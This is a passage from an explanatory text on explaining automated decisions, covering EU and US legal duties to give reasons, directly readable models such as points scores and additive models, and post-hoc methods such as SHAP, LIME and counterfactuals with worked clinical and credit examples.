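The ruling largely settled an argument about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. A right to "obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding by itself, and Article 22 omits it. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that people had a right to general information about a system but not to reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. The CJEU reasoned similarly, holding that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

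The right still covers only solely automated decisions, so it does not apply if an employee considers the camper's whole application and gives the score little weight. Article 86 of the AI Act covers credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

The Digital Omnibus might also have weakened Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticised the move away from a prohibition. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the national governments then dropped the change from their first draft compromise. The Council of the EU paper of April 2026 keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but clarifies in companies' favour that an automated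 decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A phone company could then automate its credit checks without showing that its staff could not do them.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI half of the package on 7 May 2026, but by June the two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Article 22 keeps its current wording until the Parliament and the Council agree on a new one.

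### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must send an adverse-action notice with the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023).

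The official commentary on Regulation B puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for a low score, the lender must tell her so, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, so an American notice can be less informative in that respect than the explanation the CJEU requires.

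A low total in a scoring system rarely has one obvious reason, and the commentary allows more than one method for choosing which reasons to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two methods can produce different reasons, as these invented figures show.

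| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Recent applications for credit | 20 | 25 | 28 |

The same score can be correctly explained in two ways, depending on who the applicant is compared with. The applicant falls furthest short on credit history when compared with people who just passed (15 points, versus 10 on debt), but on debt when compared with all applicants (25 points, versus 20 on credit history).

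Lenders can also give false reasons for decisions made by people. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with good credit and a steady income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The journal suggests giving the reason as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". The bank should not write "insufficient income", since his present income was sufficient, or "immigration status", if that was not the reason.

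The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, used to give lenders guidance on how these requirements applied to AI. In a 2022 circular, it told them not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In a second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), it warned them not to pick reasons from its sample checklist when none of those reasons was accurate. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require.

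The withdrawal did not change the duty, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the main changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. They took effect on 21 July 2026 despite a pending lawsuit, according to National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor*. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the Bureau issued a new "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May 2026. That report is unconfirmed, and the circular it describes closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 in number and content, so a lender would do better to rely on the regulation.

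States are adding their own duties. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's implementing rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

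### Whether a post-hoc explanation could meet the CJEU's standard

Suppose the camper's credit score came from a boosted-tree model with 300 inputs, and she got 580 points when she needed 600. Nobody at the lender can find the reason by inspecting the model, so any explanation will be post-hoc. The CJEU's standard does not seem to rule this out, because the word "actually" requires the explanation to be true, and a post-hoc explanation can be true.

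The lender could change one input and run the model again. If three years at her address instead of four months would have given her 612 points, the lender can tell her so. That explanation would accurately describe the model, and it is the kind the CJEU suggested.

A true counterfactual could still mislead her. For example, a different postcode might also have given her 640 points, but the lender might mention only the time at her address because that sounds more reasonable. She would then not learn that the lender used her postcode. This explanation would probably fall short, because she must be able to understand which of her data the lender used. The lender would do better to list the data that entered the score and tell her which changes would have mattered most.

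The lender could also fit a simpler model to the complex one's behaviour for applicants like her, and explain the simpler model instead. The CJEU did not specify how closely the two must match. If the simpler model gives her a low score because of her debts, but the real one did so because of her postcode, the lender has not explained the principles it actually applied. It would be worse to have a language model write reasons from her file without any connection to the scoring. Like "equal weighting", those reasons might sound reassuring but have little to do with the refusal.

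The camper could not detect any of this from the explanation alone. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let a person verify that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU gave her access to her data and to an explanation, but not the means to verify it, and left the protected material to authorities and courts. They could test an explanation by running the lender's model, if the lender had kept the version and the data it used that day.

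In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. Its examiners later found car lenders whose scoring models used more than a thousand inputs. JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that lenders had not validated that their methods for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

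## Whether to use a model that can be read directly

A lender or hospital that cannot validate its post-hoc explanations could instead use a directly readable model, which needs no separate explanation. When the inputs are named facts in a table, such as laboratory results or payment histories, such models are usually almost as accurate as less readable ones. They are much harder to build for images and free text.

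### Working a points score by hand

Suppose the surgeon planning a bowel operation uses this invented score to estimate the risk of sepsis in the 90 days afterwards.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 70 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Blood albumin below 35 g/L | 2 |
| Operation on the rectum | 1 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |

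The surgeon's patient is 74, has no diabetes and an albumin of 31, and needs an operation on the colon. He gets one point for age and two for albumin, so his risk of sepsis is 11.9%. The risks come from the logistic formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the total points minus 5. The surgeon can also read a counterfactual explanation from the table, since an albumin of 36 would have left him with one point and a risk of 1.8%. The table doesn't show whether raising his albumin would make sepsis less likely.

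Doctors have written hundreds of such scores themselves, but a program can also choose the points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes one called RiskSLIM, which looks for whole numbers $b_j$ between −10 and 10 that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\times(\text{number of findings with points}).$$

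Here $x_{ij}$ is finding $j$ in past patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first term is larger when the score fits the past patients worse. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each finding used in the score, so a finding is included only if it improves the fit by more than $\lambda$. Requiring whole-number points makes the best score hard to find. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is easier, but Rudin says it tends to give inaccurate scores.

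### From points to curves

The invented score treats a patient of 71 and a patient of 95 alike. A generalised additive model avoids this by giving each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

$$z=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n).$$

To get a patient's risk, you read the height of each curve at the patient's value, add the heights to the constant $\beta_0$, and convert the sum to a probability with the same logistic formula. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

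Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind to predict deaths from pneumonia. They centred each curve on an average of zero, so a positive value raises the risk above the baseline. The baseline was about −2.2, or a risk of one in ten. The age curve was −0.27 for patients under 50, near zero at 70 and +0.35 at 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C added at least one point. If a fever that high adds one point and all other curves are at zero, an 86-year-old's sum is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.85, which gives a risk of 30%. A 45-year-old with the same fever gets −1.47, or 19%.

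Some inputs matter in combination, so the model also had terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader sees as coloured grids. The grid for age and cancer, for example, shows that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

### The pneumonia study

The data came from a large project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

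In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the care worked well. A program that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk when deciding on admissions would have sent home people who survived only because of that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since they were trained on similar records. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. So they chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy, because anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive or zero.

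Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Their model had a curve for each of the 46 inputs and terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see the effect in the asthma curve and delete the curve or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

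They trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the rest. In a second, much larger study, they predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUROC for both studies.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
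| Random forest (many averaged decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model was the most accurate on pneumonia and about as accurate as boosted trees on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they were probably about as good as the additive model.

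These figures are for the model with the asthma pattern still in it. The asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so a corrected model would probably score slightly worse on them but be much safer for deciding admissions. A hospital that chose its model by test accuracy alone could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models, and that explaining a black box (a model too complicated to follow, or one its owner keeps secret) is a poor substitute.

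Rudin says that with structured data and meaningful inputs, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. Being able to read a model can also help make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Her team improved the predictions much more because they could read the models and find mistakes in the data.

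She also gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. Many models usually fit a limited set of records with nearly equal accuracy, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data, so a developer still has to look for a simple model and may not find one.

Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations cannot match the black box everywhere, because an explanation that did would be a readable replacement for it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the remaining 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even close agreement can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal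 history, so it could have helped to predict the scores even if COMPAS made no use of race beyond those correlations.

This objection is weaker against a lender that reruns its credit model with one input changed, but this test covers only the changes someone thought to try.

Readable models also have practical advantages. A judge who can see that a score ignores the seriousness of the current charge knows to consider that seriousness herself. Simple models leave less room for clerical mistakes because they need fewer entries. On a form with 130 entries, if each has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

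Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists. That is hard to prove, so this version would probably rule out nearly all black boxes in such decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, looks more workable and would give a hospital the comparison it needs. Makers have little reason to report this voluntarily, since it is hard to charge for a model that consists of three short rules.

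### What a readable model can still hide

An input's name can mislead even when the reader can see every curve. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a blood urea nitrogen of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model gave those patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy, so a curve labelled as a laboratory value partly reflected doctors' impressions, as the antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis model. The heart-rate curve had a similar problem, since 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. A reader can spot such problems in a readable model, but only if she knows how the hospital keeps its records.

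One input can also stand in for another. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated artificial data in which three inputs directly affected the outcome. One of the three was the square of a fourth input plus a little noise. An additive model with the three correct inputs had an average error of 0.528. When they replaced the squared input with the fourth input, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Both models were readable and about equally accurate, but someone reading them would reach different conclusions about which inputs mattered.

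The Rashomon set is a problem for a doctor reading the model's curves. If many models fit equally well, those curves are only one of several possible versions. One patient in the readmission study had a predicted risk of 93%, and the four largest contributions came from his number of hospital stays ever, in the past year, in the past six months and in the past three months. A stay in the past three months counts in all four. Another model might have put most of the weight on one of them and predicted much the same risk.

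A faithful account of the model also doesn't describe causes in the body. The asthma curve correctly showed how the model used asthma, but it would have been badly misleading about the disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves rest on correlations and would change if someone added or removed an input and retrained the model. Their age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. They wondered whether retirement or a change of insurance explained the first jump, and whether doctors treating patients over 85 differently explained the second, but either jump could also be an artifact of how the model was fitted. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that his age raised his score, but she would need other evidence to say how his age affects his chances.

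### Attempts to make image models readable

A score that assigns points to each pixel of an X-ray makes no sense, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. A doctor's typed summary has a similar problem until someone turns it into named findings.

A concept bottleneck model adds that step for images. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a network $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of named concepts, $\hat c=g(x)$, and a second part $f$ computes the label from the list, $\hat y=f(\hat c)$. The concepts for a chest X-ray might be fluid around the lung, a collapsed lobe and an enlarged heart, and $f$ could be as simple as a points score. If the model lists fluid but a radiologist sees none, the radiologist could correct that entry and have $f$ recompute the diagnosis.

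The concepts may contain information that their names don't describe. The network usually gives each one as a number between 0 and 1, and the difference between 0.83 and 0.81 for "fluid" can encode something else about the image, such as which scanner produced it. Training will preserve that extra information if it improves the diagnoses. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one sign of it, which is that the model predicts the label more accurately than the true concepts alone would allow. Correcting a concept by hand may then make the diagnosis worse, because the correction removes the extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that even accurate concepts can leak, so checking that the model is usually right about fluid isn't enough.

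*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more information the predicted concepts carried about the label than their true values did. The standard design scored 0.052, and two variants scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Each score came from a single training run, but the fourth still shows that a low leakage score doesn't mean the concepts explain the output.

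Developers can reduce leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Accuracy then depends on whether the list of concepts covers everything relevant to the diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that confining a model to its concepts can make it substantially less accurate. If that happens, the developer has to choose between better predictions and concepts that represent only what their names describe.

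Rudin favours prototype networks for images. During training, such a network selects parts of the training images as prototypes of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new image, it compares every prototype with every patch of the image, keeps the best match for each prototype, and adds up the weighted similarities. The explanation "this part looks like that one" therefore describes the actual calculation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

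But the similarity is a distance between two lists of numbers inside the network, and it need not match what people see as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) added specially designed noise to a few patches of an image and got very high similarity scores for matches that made no sense to a human. An ordinary X-ray would not contain such noise, but *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which used human annotators to evaluate these networks, also found that the networks' similarity did not agree with people's.

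The review *This looks like what?* (2025) points out that users often can't tell whether a match is about colour, shape or both. A radiologist who reads "this shadow looks like that tumour", for example, would have to guess whether the program had matched the outline or the brightness. Showing several examples of each prototype, as *This Looks Like Those* (2023) proposes, narrows down what the match might mean. The box that marks the matching part can also be wrong, because the program gets it by enlarging a coarse grid of similarities to the size of the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) offers a test for misplaced boxes.

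### The accuracy cost in recent comparisons

For data in tables, most of the recent evidence supports Rudin. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven additive models with five black boxes on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested six methods on 24 real datasets. LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree method, had an average AUROC of 0.9094, and the explainable boosting machine, a recent version of the additive model with feature pairs, had 0.9080, a difference of 14 correctly ranked pairs in 10,000.

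The additive models in that study needed an average of 2,278 table entries to describe their curves and grids. Three compact methods used between 133 and 140 rules or terms and scored about 0.90, so most of the small loss in accuracy came from making the model short. The difference in reading effort is smaller than the difference in counts, because a reader can take in a curve of fifty entries at a glance. On three small medical datasets, with 155 to 768 patients, the better of Krishnamoorthy's own two compact methods beat all the others by 0.005 to 0.01. Choosing the better of the two after seeing the results slightly inflates that margin.

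*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that its additive model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods across 300 datasets. The researchers then removed whole regions of the data from training on 40 datasets and tested the models on those regions, as if a hospital had started treating a kind of patient it had never seen. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, the only other method in this test. However, the model includes a term for every possible pair of inputs, which would mean 1,035 grids for the pneumonia data, so few doctors would call it readable even though it is additive.

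In some cases, a directly readable model loses more accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, which means the black box ranks 17 more pairs correctly per 1,000. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with post-hoc explanations can be a good combination, because predictors built from the explanations lost little accuracy. This challenges Rudin's argument, although accurate predictions from an explanation do not prove that it is faithful for a particular patient. Additive models also do worse when the outcome depends on several inputs acting together (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026).

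No single readable method can be recommended for diagnosis in general. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For tasks with a yes-or-no answer, the ranking was not stable, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train.

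### When a readable model is the right choice

A readable model is the right choice if the inputs are already named facts, the loss of accuracy on the hospital's own patients is acceptable, and someone who knows how the records came about reads the model before anyone uses it. Without that reader, the asthma rule would have gone unnoticed in an additive model, just as in a neural network.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple regression or decision tree, moving on to additive models, and measuring how much performance improves with each increase in complexity. A hospital should express the improvement as changes in missed cases and false alarms at the threshold it will use, because it is hard to infer either from a difference of 0.017 in AUROC. If a black box would catch many more cases, its tested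 accuracy may matter more than being able to read it.

The case for a directly readable model is strongest when people need to contest its output. With a points score, a patient who disputes his albumin result can subtract the two points it added and work out his new risk, without trusting a separate method such as SHAP, which assigns a number to each input of a black box. A borrower who is refused a loan can check her score in the same way, though the lender must still choose whom to compare her with before it can name the principal reasons for the refusal. The case is weaker for recommending a product such as a stove because less is at stake, though some recommender systems are also readable.

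The sepsis estimate before surgery suits a readable model well, since it has four named inputs and the surgeon has weeks to check them. The language-model adviser can't be readable in this sense, but the hospital could limit the language model to picking out findings from the doctor's summary, have the doctor confirm each one, and calculate the risk with a points score. Nobody could see how the language model found "low albumin" in the summary, but the doctor could check it against the laboratory report.

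## Calculating which inputs moved a score

A hospital that chooses a boosted-tree model because it catches more cases cannot read the reasons for a score from the model itself. But it can rerun the model with some of the patient's findings altered and see how the score changes. Three common post-hoc methods rely on such reruns. SHAP and LIME produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input moved the output, and the third method finds counterfactual explanations.

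These methods can give several different answers about the same patient without any error in the arithmetic, because the answers depend on what she is compared with. Someone has to choose that comparison before there is a single answer to how much her lactate mattered.

### Dividing a sepsis score among three findings

A hypothetical model estimates the risk of sepsis from fever, low blood pressure and high lactate. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.

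| Findings present | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Fever | 10% |
| Low pressure | 15% |
| High lactate | 15% |
| Fever and low pressure | 20% |
| Fever and high lactate | 20% |
| Low pressure and high lactate | 45% |
| All three | 50% |

A patient with fever, high lactate and low blood pressure has a risk of 50%, and a reference patient with none of these has 5%, which leaves a difference of 45 percentage points to explain. Fever adds 5 points regardless of the other findings. High lactate adds 10 points if the patient's blood pressure is normal but 30 if it is low, because the model adds more risk for the two together than for each separately.

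SHAP deals with this by averaging each finding's effect over every possible order. For each order, it starts from the reference patient, switches the findings to the real patient's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the risk. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based the method on Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

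| Order of switching | Fever | Pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, pressure, lactate | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Fever, lactate, pressure | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Pressure, fever, lactate | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Pressure, lactate, fever | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Lactate, fever, pressure | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Lactate, pressure, fever | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 20 | 20 |

The usual formula gives the same averages without listing the orders:

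$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ findings, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the findings in $S$ have the patient's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the findings in $S$ come before finding $i$. For lactate, the sum is $\frac13(15-5)+\frac16(20-10)+\frac16(45-15)+\frac13(50-20)=20$.

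The figures of 10, 20 and 30 points for lactate are all correct. Lactate adds 10 points to the risk when it comes first and 30 when it comes last. SHAP gives the average, 20, by splitting the extra risk from the combination equally between pressure and lactate. No single rerun of this model changes the risk by 20 points when only lactate changes.

Lundberg and Lee defend the averaging with a proof. Among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, they showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

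- The numbers and the reference output add up to the patient's output.
- An input that is absent gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

Those conditions are sensible for sharing out a total, but a doctor who suspects that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples needs to know what the risk would be if the lactate were normal. It would be 20% instead of 50%, and that 30-point difference is more useful to her than the 20-point share.

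### Choosing the reference case

The same patient gets a different explanation from the same model when compared with someone who has low blood pressure but no other findings. The model gives this reference patient a risk of 15%, which leaves 35 points to explain. Lactate gets 30 of them, fever gets 5, and blood pressure gets 0 because both patients have low pressure. The model still uses blood pressure, and normal pressure would have cut the patient's risk from 50% to 20%. But a doctor who saw "blood pressure: 0" might conclude that the model had ignored it.

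In practice the reference is usually a group. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output, so a hospital that averages over all its patients will get different attributions from one that averages over only its intensive care patients. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, and those inputs are independent, each attribution is the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. American lenders make nearly the same calculation when they compare a refused applicant's points with an average.

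A group is also useful because most models need a value for every input. A program can't simply leave lactate out, so it fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the outputs. The number of combinations doubles with each input, from 8 for three findings to about 70 trillion for the 46 inputs of the pneumonia model. Programs therefore sample some of the combinations or use shortcuts designed for one kind of model, such as trees. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general approximations assume that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Sepsis patients' inputs are rarely independent, and a hospital with a linear model would have little need for SHAP.

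### Fitting a simple model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a small model around a single case in five steps:

1. Break the case into parts a person can understand, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by switching some of the parts off.
3. Run the large model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is greater the closer the copy is to the original.
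5. Fit a linear model with a limited number of parts to the weighted outputs, and report its coefficients.

The fitting step minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2$, where $f$ is the large model, $g$ is the small one, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of copy $z$.

For the sepsis patient, the regression can use each of the eight combinations once, with a combination's weight cut to a quarter for every finding that is switched off. The fitted model gives fever 5 points, pressure 26 and lactate 26, on top of a constant of −7.8. It estimates the patient's risk as 49.2%, close to the true output of 50%, but gives an impossible −7.8% for a patient with no findings. With equal weights, lactate would get 20 points, and its coefficient moves towards 30 as the weights concentrate more on the patient. Whoever sets the weights therefore affects the explanation. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing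 them by rule of thumb, and derive a set that makes the same kind of regression produce Shapley values.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program's 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing would not have revealed a problem on its own, but LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it.

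Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if the large model is strongly non-linear even near the patient, a linear model may not describe it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the small model matches the large one on the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. A hospital could easily do this, since LIME already has both sets of outputs. They considered the method fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A hospital can check for this uncertainty by running LIME several times on the same patient.

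### Finding a change that would alter the output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining automated decisions to people by describing a change that would have produced a different result, ideally the smallest such change. For example, a refused borrower might be told that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

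Suppose the invented sepsis model raises an alert when a patient's risk reaches 30%. To find a counterfactual, a program changes one finding at a time. With a normal temperature, the patient's risk would be 45%, so the alert would still go off. With either normal blood pressure or normal lactate, her risk would be 20%, and there would be no alert. A note could therefore truthfully read "no alert if her lactate had been normal" or "no alert if her blood pressure had been normal". A doctor who saw only one of these notes would not learn that the alert also depended on the other finding.

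Choosing the closest counterfactual is harder when the inputs are measurements. Someone has to decide whether a fall in lactate from 4 to 2 is a smaller change than a rise in blood pressure from 85 to 100, and the model's output doesn't determine the answer. A credit model with 300 inputs also has 44,850 pairs of inputs that a program could change together. Wachter and colleagues accept that there may be many valid counterfactuals, and often prefer to give several, chosen to suit the case, instead of only the closest.

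People cannot act on some true counterfactuals. The surgeon's 74-year-old patient would have had a risk of 4.7% instead of 11.9% if he had been under 70. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering whether a person can change the input. That makes sense for giving advice, but less so when the patient wants to contest a decision, because he may need to know that his age counted against him.

Wachter and colleagues point out that counterfactuals describe the model, not causes in the world. Clinicians may misread them in other ways too. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart clinicians explanations from a prototype heart-failure warning system. Six found something unclear about the counterfactuals, and one misunderstanding was reading separate alternatives as a sequence.

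### When inputs rise and fall together

Correlated inputs are a problem for SHAP because it has to fill in values for the inputs it leaves out. For example, a model might give a risk of 40% if the laboratory reports high lactate and 10% otherwise. The record also contains a bedside meter reading that always agrees with the laboratory, but the model doesn't use the meter reading. If one patient in five has high lactate, the average risk is 16%, so for a patient with high lactate SHAP has 24 percentage points to divide among the inputs.

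One version of SHAP fills each gap with values from patients in general. It gives the laboratory result all 24 points and the bedside reading none, which correctly describes the model. To do so, it has to run the model on a combination that no patient has: a high bedside reading with a normal laboratory result. This is harmless here, but a model that used both readings might give arbitrary outputs for combinations absent from its training data.

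Another version fills in missing values only from patients who share the findings already included. This avoids impossible patients, but the bedside reading now reveals the laboratory result, so each gets 12 points even though the model ignores one of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers showing that this version can give large attributions to completely irrelevant inputs.

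The difference would matter for a model like Epic's first sepsis score, which used antibiotic orders. Doctors are more likely to order antibiotics for patients with a fever. If a program filled in missing inputs with values from similar patients, it could attribute some of the order's effect on the score to the fever, making the model look more medically sensible than it was. Lundberg and Lee's proof doesn't establish which version is better, because it guarantees a single answer only after someone has chosen how to represent a missing input.

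*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a proof that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions if just one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes giving one number to the whole group instead. Grouping also helps with the first sepsis example. If pressure and lactate count as one finding, they add 40 points whether fever comes before or after them. The doctor loses the separate figure for lactate, but that figure depended on how SHAP split a joint effect.

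### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

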